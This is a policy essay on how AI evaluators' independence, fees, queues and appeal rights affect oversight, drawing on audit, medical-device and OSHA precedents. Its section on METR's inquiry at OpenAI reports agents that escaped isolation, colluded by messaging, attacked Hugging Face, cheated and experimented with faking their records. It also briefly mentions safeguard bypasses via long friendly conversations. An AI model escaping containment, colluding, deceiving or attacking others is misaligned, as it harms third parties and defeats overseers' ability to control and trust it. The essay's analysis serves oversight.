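
Concern for its reputation should make an evaluator more careful, because it will struggle to sell reports that nobody believes. Even Gujarat offers some evidence for this, since auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices there. The established garages in New York may also have had more reputation to lose than the newcomers, although they already had regular customers and so had less need to attract new ones with easy passes.

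Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large firms, but they say recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without supervision. The credit rating market had very few large firms, and ratings were still inflated.

Reputation restrains an evaluator only if its clients want reports that other people trust. A Gujarat factory mostly needed a document to file with the regulator, and a New York driver needed a passing result. An AI developer trying to persuade a sceptical insurer might pay more for a strict evaluator. A developer that only has to satisfy a legal requirement, as in Illinois, has less reason to, although the summaries published there may help if readers can tell good audits from bad ones.

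### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR refuses payment from developers for its independent assessments, which should remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But an inquiry in summer 2026 showed that an evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

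| Subject | Terms of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Time | Two days at OpenAI's offices at first, extended to six |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
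| Main model | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry |

The credits attracted the most attention. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) compares them with the market-rate fees that SB 813 permits. METR could not use the credits to pay salaries, so they were a weaker temptation than a fee of the same size, but they still affected how METR worked. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

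The shortage of time could have done more damage. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set only on the third visit. METR says the extra visits greatly deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have chosen not to.

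The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the planned fixes were adequate and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Those are the questions a regulator or customer would most want answered. The investigators also couldn't test the main model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

### The dispute over publication

OpenAI used its right to redact. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. The two organisations agreed on wording to mark the gaps, and METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

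METR worried that a developer might not invite outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. It disclosed in a footnote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on future access can affect an evaluator's report, even when the developer pays no fee.

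In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader argued that nobody could call it independent while OpenAI could censor it and refuse METR access next time. Others complained about the small team and narrow scope. But one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return, and another thought the report much better than having only the company's version.

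Despite OpenAI's control, the report is unflattering to the company. It describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents cheating, breaking into another company's systems and experimenting with faking their own records. The restrictions affected which questions METR could ask more than how it answered them.

A careless reader could also give the report too much weight. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the METR and Redwood work as a "third-party assessment" that informed the company's own analysis. The two reports came out on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreed scope did not include checking the company's claims.

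METR had obtained better publication terms a few months earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Working with four developers at once may have helped METR get these terms, because it depended less on any one of them and a company that withdrew would have stood out.

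### Levels of access

Developers control access to their models, and researchers who test them without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). At the lowest level of access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. This is enough to find some dangerous answers, but not enough for many rigorous audits. An evaluator learns more if it can also see the model's written reasoning, test unreleased versions, read internal records and interview staff. METR had several of these kinds of access at OpenAI, but OpenAI still chose and supplied the data.

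Draft EU rules would let the European Commission demand the deepest level of access, the same as the developer's own employees have. This would include a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports the draft because some serious risks cannot be found by questioning a model from outside. These powers would apply to the Commission's own evaluations, so an evaluator that a developer hires would still have to negotiate for access.

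In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, which could narrow that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving such evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work, so that a developer could not restrict them once they began to find problems. It also proposes legal protection for evaluators and safeguards for their independence.

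In return, the developer could require security measures such as company-managed laptops, escorts, activity logs and a right to revoke access. These are reasonable when an evaluator handles the company's most valuable secrets. But the logs could show the developer which leads the evaluator is following, and the developer could revoke access when the evaluator is about to find something embarrassing. The paper warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. One remedy would be to let the developer suspend access in an emergency but require an outside arbitrator to confirm the decision within a few days.

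Embedding also puts evaluators among the people whose work they judge. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, even if they try. The Gujarat results suggest that good incentives can overcome much of this bias. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator may spend months with a developer's staff.

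An evaluator's dependence on the developer can influence its choice of method as well as its conclusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an argument that this dependence favours quick, numerical tests over slower studies of how a system affects people. The evaluator might therefore answer the easiest question honestly but tell the developer little about more important ones.

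### Which remedies the evidence supports

**Assignment by a third party** has the best evidence, but the Gujarat experiment tested it together with other changes, including rechecks of the evaluators' work. It didn't test a pooled fund that chose evaluators without rechecking them. Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because dozens of firms could take the same measurements and more volunteered than the researchers needed. In AI, the assigner would have to match specialists to jobs. For general-purpose models, the European Commission could choose from the 60 independent experts it appointed in June 2026, according to Stan.

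A **fixed term** can be a maximum, which forces the client to change evaluators after a few years, or a guarantee, which prevents the client from dismissing an evaluator that finds problems. Gujarat already had a maximum term, and the auditors cheated anyway, perhaps because a lenient firm could always find another factory. The experiment gives some support to guaranteed terms, because factories could not replace their assigned auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where an evaluator needs a long time to understand a client. Longer appointments would suit evaluations of AI developers, whose systems and records are complicated.

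**A ban on result-based pay** is worth having because it prevents the crudest form of bribery, but it leaves evaluators with other reasons to be lenient. The New York garages charged the same fee whatever the test result, and were lenient because they wanted future business. METR took no fee and still worried about future access.

The New York study indirectly supports **a ban on consulting for clients**, because garages there could earn far more from a satisfied driver's repairs than from the test. An AI evaluator that also sold safety advice would face the same temptation to please its clients. But the study did not compare repair garages with businesses that only test cars, and an evaluator that did no consulting would still want its contract renewed.

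**Recusal and cooling-off periods** address a different danger, that an individual evaluator owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there. None of these studies included them. The danger is real in a field where people often move between evaluators and AI companies. But long cooling-off periods could exclude many of the few qualified people, so a short one combined with disclosure may be better.

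Minimum conditions that evaluators set for themselves, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's, can ease the competitive pressure to accept bad contracts, because an evaluator that turns one down needs to know that its rivals will too. But one respected firm willing to accept weaker conditions could undermine the arrangement, and the forum has no power over evaluators that do not join.

**A right to publish** would have helped METR, but it can't make a timid evaluator honest. The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to the regulator and still invented the figures. Publication helps when an evaluator has found something the developer wants to hide or soften. The right shouldn't be unlimited, because developers have legitimate secrets and careless publication could help a hacker. The contract could allow redactions only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, security and privacy, and let an outsider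 settle disputes. The evaluator could also send a full copy to a regulator, as Illinois allows.

Most of these remedies are much weaker if the developer can refuse the evaluator further access. A legal right of access would remove the worry METR described in its footnote. Evaluators that refuse fees would still need other income, and Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the work required.

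## Fees, queues and small developers

Keeping evaluators honest can be expensive: the pool in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying them, and rechecks, longer appointments and deeper access would all add to the cost of evaluating AI. A large developer may hardly notice the expense, but a small one may be unable to pay, or may run out of money while waiting for an evaluation. Its system would then stay off the market even though no evaluator had found anything wrong with it.

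### The same fee for two companies

AI evaluation has no standard price, but a fee from another field can illustrate the problem. In 2011 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, set a fee of $17,750 for reviewing a new testing laboratory's application, according to *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Suppose an AI evaluator charges the same amount per evaluation to two developers, one with $1 million in annual revenue and the other with $1 billion. Both update their systems six times a year.

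| | Total fee | Share of $1 million in revenue | Share of $1 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation at launch | $17,750 | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| A full evaluation at launch and after each update | $124,250 | 12.4% | 0.012% |
| A full evaluation at launch, then a check of each update at a quarter of the price | $44,375 | 4.4% | 0.004% |

The first fee is a minor burden for the small developer, but paying it again after every update takes an eighth of its revenue. Checking only what has changed lowers this cost a lot, if the evaluator can tell which old results still hold. A developer that builds on another company's model has less control over the cost, because it may need a new evaluation whenever that company changes the model.

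Real prices could be much higher. Brundage and colleagues estimated at least $300,000 for their most basic audit of a frontier developer, which would take 30% of the small company's revenue. A maker of ordinary chatbots should need a cheaper audit, but it would also have to pay staff to prepare documents and answer questions.

### Medical devices in Europe

European medical device makers have long dealt with fees and queues. The 2017 device law made the queue worse at first because every notified body needed a new designation. Only 18 had one in 2020. The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

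By February 2026 there were 53 notified bodies, including one that assesses only diagnostic tests, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The institute surveys notified bodies for the European Commission. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the consultancy EY has studied device manufacturers, also for the Commission.

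| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Applications up to February 2026 | 32,898 | Notified bodies |
| Certificates issued up to February 2026 | 18,010 | Notified bodies |
| Applications refused up to February 2026 | 989 | Notified bodies |
| Time to certify a quality system | 13 to 18 months at 62% of bodies, 6 to 12 months at 30% | Notified bodies |
| Time to certify a quality system and a product | 13 to 18 months at 51% of bodies, 19 to 24 months at 31% | Notified bodies |
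| Companies that have cut their product ranges | More than half | EY's study of manufacturers |

Notified bodies have been catching up, as certificates rose from about a quarter of applications in March 2023 to more than half by February 2026. The gap of nearly 15,000 between applications and certificates is not the length of the queue, because the application count includes those that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates.

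About 9,700 of the applications, or 30%, were for changes to devices that already had a certificate. If each change to an AI system needed approval, updates could easily take up most of an evaluator's time and leave new developers waiting behind established ones.

In practice, manufacturers also have fewer than 53 evaluators to choose from. Of the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, and 33 had each issued fewer than 300. In the Austrian institute's survey, 13 of the 52 bodies for medical devices had never issued a certificate that covered both a quality system and a product. Some of these less active bodies are new and may grow, but a manufacturer in a hurry would take a risk by hiring one.

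Notified bodies attribute much of the delay to their clients. On average, 58% of the time falls on the manufacturer's side, according to a 2025 survey summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Only 14 of 52 bodies told the Austrian institute that more than half of the files they receive are complete. These figures are plausible, but a manufacturer may spend weeks on a reply because the notified body's question was unclear, and the survey would still count those weeks as the manufacturer's. The measured time also starts only when the two sides sign a contract, which happened more than two months after the application in about a third of cases.

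Incomplete files raise the price of a review and probably hurt small companies most, since few of them employ regulatory specialists. In Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, written for the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, the notified bodies complained that incomplete files cause extra rounds of review, and asked for clear rules on billing for the extra reviews and compensation that fully covers their costs. If a notified body bills for each extra round, an inexperienced developer can't know the final price from a published fee list.

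EY's finding suggests that the burden has changed what manufacturers sell. But it covers companies of every size, so it does not show that small ones suffered more. The study also attributed the change to the complexity of the rules in general, not to certification alone. Some companies may also have dropped old products that few patients needed.

The Commission proposed a revision of the device law in December 2025. It would end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, relax the classification of some devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre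 la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states' governments adopted their own position that month. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

The German testing companies' association, TÜV-Verband, would prefer to reward manufacturers with a proven record of quality with lighter checks and lower costs, according to its *Medizinprodukte*. This would save evaluators' time, but a start-up has no record and would pay the full price. A good record can also be misleading, since PIP had more than ten years of renewed certificates when its fraud came to light.

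### How American product testing opened up

The obvious answer to a shortage of evaluators is to accredit more of them. The United States did this for testers of workplace equipment, though it took a small laboratory more than 20 years to get the result it wanted.

In the early 1970s OSHA required electrical equipment and certain other products to have approval from a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". Its rules named two, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. Other laboratories could qualify in theory, but OSHA gave them no way to do so in practice. It published a procedure in 1973 but never used it, partly because of the cost.

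Leonard Frier, who had started MET Laboratories in Baltimore as its only employee, applied in May 1974. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977, and OSHA promised a solution within months. MET sued in 1982. OSHA settled and agreed to remove the two names from its rules, but missed the March 1984 deadline. MET sued again, and in December 1987 an irritated federal judge gave OSHA 120 days. The new rule came out in April 1988.

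Even then the laboratories did not compete on equal terms. MET needed OSHA's approval for each new test standard and each new site, which could take months or years. UL and Factory Mutual had temporary recognition for five years without those limits, and in 1993 OSHA prepared to extend it indefinitely. MET sued a third time, and in 1995 the judge ordered OSHA to complete its reviews of UL and Factory Mutual. OSHA formally recognised UL that June.

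OSHA had expected competition to make testing cheaper and faster. It reasoned in the Federal Register (1988) that testing made up so little of a product's cost that manufacturers would pay for it even after a large price rise, so the two laboratories had little reason to economise. It admitted that it had no figures showing a net benefit.

The expectation seems to have been right. According to Compliance Engineering Magazine, by 1995 manufacturers could get quotes from several laboratories, prices had fallen and waits were much shorter. But the magazine gave no figures and clearly sympathised with MET. UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying appliances and similar equipment. PSMA's *Safety Compliance Testing*, a later article for power supply engineers, complains that the recognised laboratories now bill by the hour. It advises readers to shop around, which they could not have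 done in 1980.

There is less evidence about rigour. OSHA's lead auditor found that UL ran programmes in which clients did much of the testing themselves, and that the programmes appeared to exceed what the rules allowed. Shutting down UL was impractical, and nobody had shown that the programmes endangered anyone. OSHA therefore issued a new interpretation of the rules in March 1995 that let any recognised laboratory accept a manufacturer's test data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory made the final decision.

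This relaxed the rule for everybody, but mainly to accommodate a dominant laboratory, so it is weak evidence that competition made testers lenient, as it did with New York's garages. It better supports opening a market early, because a government would find it just as hard to suspend an AI evaluator for breaking the rules if most developers had come to depend on it.

### Exemptions and discounts

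The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt those below a revenue threshold, which is easy to check and costs a start-up nothing. Illinois requires audits only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve its licensed evaluations for companies ten times that size.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. PIP would almost certainly have fallen far below the Illinois threshold. A small AI company could download a powerful model, remove its safeguards and sell the result to anyone. A revenue threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it or to move risky work into a smaller firm.

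The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by basing most of its duties on what a system does. A three-person company that sells face recognition may therefore need assessment by a notified body, just as a large company does. This covers more of the dangerous systems but brings back the problem of the fixed fee. An exemption could combine the two approaches by excusing small developers only when their systems cannot plausibly cause serious harm, though somebody would have to judge that for each type of system.

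Exemptions do little for a small developer whose customers expect an evaluation anyway, so the price matters too. The AI Act requires lower assessment fees for small firms, in proportion to their size, market and other indicators, but it sets no percentage and provides no money for the discount. The notified body must absorb the loss or charge its larger clients more. A fully booked body would earn more by serving large developers first, so small developers might pay less but wait longer. The discount also conflicts with Team-NB's request for full payment for the extra work caused by incomplete files.

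A levy could separate what a developer pays from what its evaluation costs. If the two companies in the example each paid 0.1% of revenue, the small one would contribute $1,000 and the large one $1 million. Together they would pay for 56 evaluations at OSHA's price. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose a fund that would charge by the complexity of the evaluation. This is fairer to large developers but could bankrupt a small company with a complicated system.

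Large developers would object that they were paying for their competitors' evaluations. A developer that pays almost nothing also has little reason to finish its system and documents before applying, and notified bodies already receive too many incomplete files. A modest charge for each extra round of review would discourage premature applications without pricing anybody out.

### Cheaper and faster evaluations

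Free, shared tests would reduce the cost of each evaluation, because evaluators would not each have to design their own. A small developer could run the tests and fix obvious faults before applying. But developers could tune their systems to the public tests, so a public body would have to keep paying experts to write new ones.

Reusing the evaluation of an upstream model would probably save small developers the most. If an evaluator has already tested a frontier model's knowledge of pathogens, testing it again for every maths tutor built on that model would be wasteful. OSHA's 1995 interpretation is a precedent, since it allowed but did not require laboratories to accept one another's data.

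However, the tutor's developer may have changed the model in ways that weaken its safeguards, so the evaluator has to check which of the old results still apply. An error in the first evaluation would also spread to every product that relied on it. Illinois-style summaries would not contain enough detail for this, so reuse would depend on Kalkar and colleagues' proposed duty for model developers to share information.

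Deadlines help a company that is running out of cash, but they can also produce careless decisions. PIP's design file, for example, passed in 19 days. A rushed evaluator could also refuse a system for lack of time to understand it. It seems fair to stop the clock while the evaluator waits for the developer's answers, but the deadline would then cover only the 42% of the total time that notified bodies say they spend themselves. An evaluator that misses the deadline should lose part of its fee. Applications still undecided at the deadline should not pass automatically, because developers of bad systems would then benefit from every backlog.

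A duty to accept clients would stop evaluators from turning away small or awkward ones. In the Austrian institute's survey, notified bodies gave 524 reasons for refusing applications:

- the device was outside the body's designation (156)
- the application was incomplete (131)
- the manufacturer had misclassified the device (85)
- the body lacked the resources (30)
- the manufacturer had chosen the wrong assessment procedure (13)
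- other reasons, such as a client that stopped replying (109)

A duty to accept applications would seem to change only the 30 refusals for lack of resources, and a busy body could comply by offering an appointment two years away. Most of the other reasons for refusal are good ones, since a body that certifies wheelchairs, for example, should not be forced to assess a pacemaker.

But the survey leaves out what happens before a formal application. A notified body can discourage a small manufacturer over the telephone without formally refusing an application. Requiring evaluators to record such enquiries would take little effort and would show how often this happens.

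A duty to accept every developer could also make AI evaluators less independent. An evaluator needs to be able to reject a contract that gives it too little access or lets the developer control its report, so the duty would have to cover only developers that agree to standard terms.

### What it costs to become an evaluator

Measures that make evaluators more trustworthy can also reduce their number. OSHA expected 25 to 50 laboratories to seek recognition under its 1988 rule, but in 2012 there were 15.

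GAO found that OSHA had taken one to five years to decide the 13 applications it had most recently approved. Twelve of the 29 pending applications had been under review for more than five years, longer than the recognition itself would have lasted. OSHA had four staff to review applications, audit existing laboratories and answer other agencies' questions. Its requirements also differed from international standards in ways that confused applicants. MET's lawsuits had legally opened the market, but some of the delay had moved from testing products to approving laboratories.

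A long wait is worse for a small laboratory, which must keep trained staff and equipment ready for work it is not yet allowed to do. The application fee also matters. In the 1980s, 82% of independent American laboratories had revenues below $500,000. OSHA's application fee of $17,750 is 3.6% of a year's revenue for a firm earning $500,000, before the charges for later stages. Adding another site would cost a further $8,280. OSHA set these fees to cover about 95% of the programme's costs, whereas Singapore will accredit AI testers for free at taxpayers' expense.

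AI evaluators have other fixed costs. In the EU, a notified body must pay for permanent expert staff, insurance and cybersecurity before it earns its first fee. Strict security is reasonable for an evaluator that handles a developer's unreleased models, since one theft could do more harm than many bad evaluations. Security rules could be lighter for an evaluator that tests a finished hiring tool through the tool's public website, because that evaluator holds few secrets.

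Spending on computing power is harder to cut. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and cites a United Nations figure that only 5% of people with AI skills there have adequate computing resources. Cloud companies charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can push a project over budget. Tests in languages with little training data also cost more for the same amount of useful output. Evaluators that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, models or money they relied on were at most partly independent.

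Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a 2025 international test of AI agents led by Singapore and Britain. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. The Kenyan researchers received credit as co-authors, but they may not be able to repeat the tests on the next version of a model.

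Small evaluators elsewhere could end up in a similar position. A specialist that cannot afford designation could still work as a notified body's subcontractor, but the larger firm would decide how to use the specialist's findings. Free computing credits from developers also have a drawback, as METR discovered at OpenAI. Credits or secure computers paid for by governments would be better because the developer could not withdraw them.

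If only large firms in a few rich countries can qualify as evaluators, they are likely to test mostly what they know. A chatbot could pass every test in English and still help a fraudster who writes to it in Kiswahili.

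## Limits on an evaluator's discretion and remedies for wrongful refusals

A developer still waiting in a queue has no decision to contest. When evaluators do decide, they will sometimes be wrong. A developer whose system is wrongly failed needs a way to prove the mistake, but evaluators also need enough discretion to fail a system that looks good only in its documentation. The right balance depends on whether evaluators have more reason to avoid failing good systems or passing bad ones.

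### Why an evaluator may refuse too often

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. An evaluator believes with probability p that a system has a defect that breaks the requirements. If it approves a defective system, it suffers a loss A through lawsuits, a damaged reputation or a lost licence. If it refuses a sound system, it suffers a loss R, perhaps from angering the client. It loses nothing when it decides correctly.

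Approving has an expected cost of p × A, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. The evaluator does better by refusing when

p × A > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (A + R).

If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad for the evaluator as a wrongful refusal (A = 9 and R = 1), the evaluator refuses any system with more than a 10% chance of a defect. If a wrongful approval is only three times as bad for society, the threshold should be 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. The evaluator therefore refuses systems with a 10% to 25% chance of a defect, although society would be better off with them on the market.

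If 100 systems each have a 15% chance of a defect, about 15 are defective and 85 are sound. In this example, approving a defective system is a loss of 3 for society and 9 for the evaluator, and refusing a sound one is a loss of 1 for both. Society would lose 15 × 3 = 45 if all 100 were approved and 85 if all were refused, so it is better off with approval. The evaluator would lose 15 × 9 = 135 by approving them all and 85 by refusing them all, so even a competent evaluator acting in good faith can refuse them.

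R is higher when clients can leave. If this raises R from 1 to 3, the evaluator's threshold becomes 25%, which happens to be right for society. If it raises R to 6, the threshold becomes 40% and the evaluator approves too many defective systems. Clients may also leave after a correct refusal, which would make the evaluator even more lenient, but the model leaves this out.

An evaluator that depends on a few large developers is likely to be too lenient, and a government office that has no clients but fears a scandal is likely to be too strict. A right of appeal makes refusals more troublesome for the evaluator. This helps where evaluators are too strict, but it could do harm under a developer-pays model, where they may already be too lenient.

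Society's own threshold for refusing a model also varies with the harm the model could do. If approving a model that helps people make pathogens were a thousand times worse than refusing a harmless one, the evaluator should refuse when the chance of such a defect is 0.1% or higher.

### The case for leaving evaluators some discretion

A fixed checklist would make refusals easier to predict, but it would also stop evaluators from using what they know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on another experiment in Gujarat, which covered 960 factories and used the state regulator's own inspectors. The regulator roughly doubled inspections for one group of factories but had to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

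The researchers then modelled how the regulator used the visits it could allocate freely. It inspected half the factories less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. They estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

That estimate comes from the model rather than directly from the experiment, and the inspectors worked for the state, not the factories. Their discretion was also about where to look, so the study doesn't support letting inspectors decide how much pollution is too much. Similarly, an AI evaluator could choose which weaknesses to investigate while someone else sets the pass mark.

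AI evaluators need freedom to depart from standard tests because those tests are immature. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 200 dangerous questions in a standard test, but the evaluator notices that it answers the same questions after a long, friendly conversation. If the evaluator had to follow the standard test, it would pass the chatbot anyway.

An evaluator with complete freedom could fail a good chatbot over one strange answer that no customer would see. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this risk by having the evaluator record its plan before testing and justify any later changes. Its report would separate the results of the planned tests from anything it found by exploring. A sensible further rule would require the evaluator to run more tests before refusing a chatbot over a problem found by exploring.

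### American release decisions under unpublished criteria

In 2026 the US government intervened in the release of several AI models with far more discretion than any private evaluator has. The June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order disclaims any compulsory licence and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

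On 8 June, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company turned both models off for everyone.

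The department's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood from officials that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

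Nobody outside the government can determine whether this was a wrongful refusal, because the government has not published the requirements the models had to meet. Anthropic's account may be accurate, but the company was losing sales, and officials may have had evidence they couldn't share. A lawsuit would have been difficult, since the export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on judicial review.

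OpenAI soon faced a milder intervention. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be formally correct, but a developer that had seen Anthropic lose access to its own products would hesitate to refuse a government request.

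The administration has finished a framework for these reviews but has not published it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, lists basic facts that remain unclear, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Large developers have read the framework, but open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Small developers cannot prepare for a review when only their larger competitors know the rules.

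The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a published hacking test might help hackers. But officials can publish the rules while keeping the test secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that they publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review, and keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified.

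American free speech law holds official censors to a stricter procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board's approval before a cinema could show a film. It held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, and can block the film only briefly in the meantime. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The *Freedman* procedure would suit government gatekeepers even if courts decide weights are not speech, but it would be too demanding for an ordinary private evaluator, which could not afford to sue over every refusal.

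### Reasons and appeals under European and ISO rules

Under Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, a notified body that refuses a certificate must give the developer detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

Under Article 44 of Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, if a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons. The article also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, but it does not specify who hears the appeal, whether the developer can keep selling the system in the meantime, or how long the appeal may take. A start-up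 with six months of cash could therefore run out of money during a year-long appeal.

Article 45 requires notified bodies to report refusals to the national authority and to one another. An authority could use these reports to find a body that refuses far more systems than its competitors, or one that never refuses any. Either pattern would be worth investigating, though the body may just attract unusually weak or strong applicants.

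Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can temporarily allow a high-risk system onto its national market while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or public security. For example, this might help a country that urgently needs a biometric system to identify people after an earthquake. The authority must itself conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. A developer's financial losses alone would not qualify. AI in medical devices and other regulated products has to rely on any exceptions in the laws governing those products.

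Certifiers that follow ISO/IEC 17065 must also give reasons for a refusal and run an appeals process. The person who decides an appeal must not have worked on the original certification, or have recently advised or worked for the client. An appeals process like this is a reasonable way to correct simple errors, such as a misread test result, but the certifier is still judging its own work. An accreditation body can check that the process works properly, but it normally does not replace the certifier's verdict with its own.

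ISO/IEC 17025, the standard closest to AI capability testing, requires laboratories to handle complaints but not to offer a formal appeal, probably because a laboratory reports measurements and leaves decisions to others. That reason is weaker for AI, where customers may treat a bad test report as a refusal.

### American antitrust cases about approvals

A company that is refused approval can sometimes sue under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring against a rival and lets successful claimants recover three times their losses. Three Supreme Court cases concern private bodies whose approval a company needed.

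In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters had twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It alleged that its burner was at least as safe, efficient and durable as approved ones, that competitors influenced the tests, and that utilities belonging to the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The lower courts dismissed the case. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it let the case continue because an agreement to withhold gas could be an unlawful boycott. The Court objected to the alleged boycott rather than the failed tests, so a company that had only been refused a seal would have had a weaker case. An AI equivalent would be several cloud companies agreeing not to host any model without a certificate from a body they controlled.

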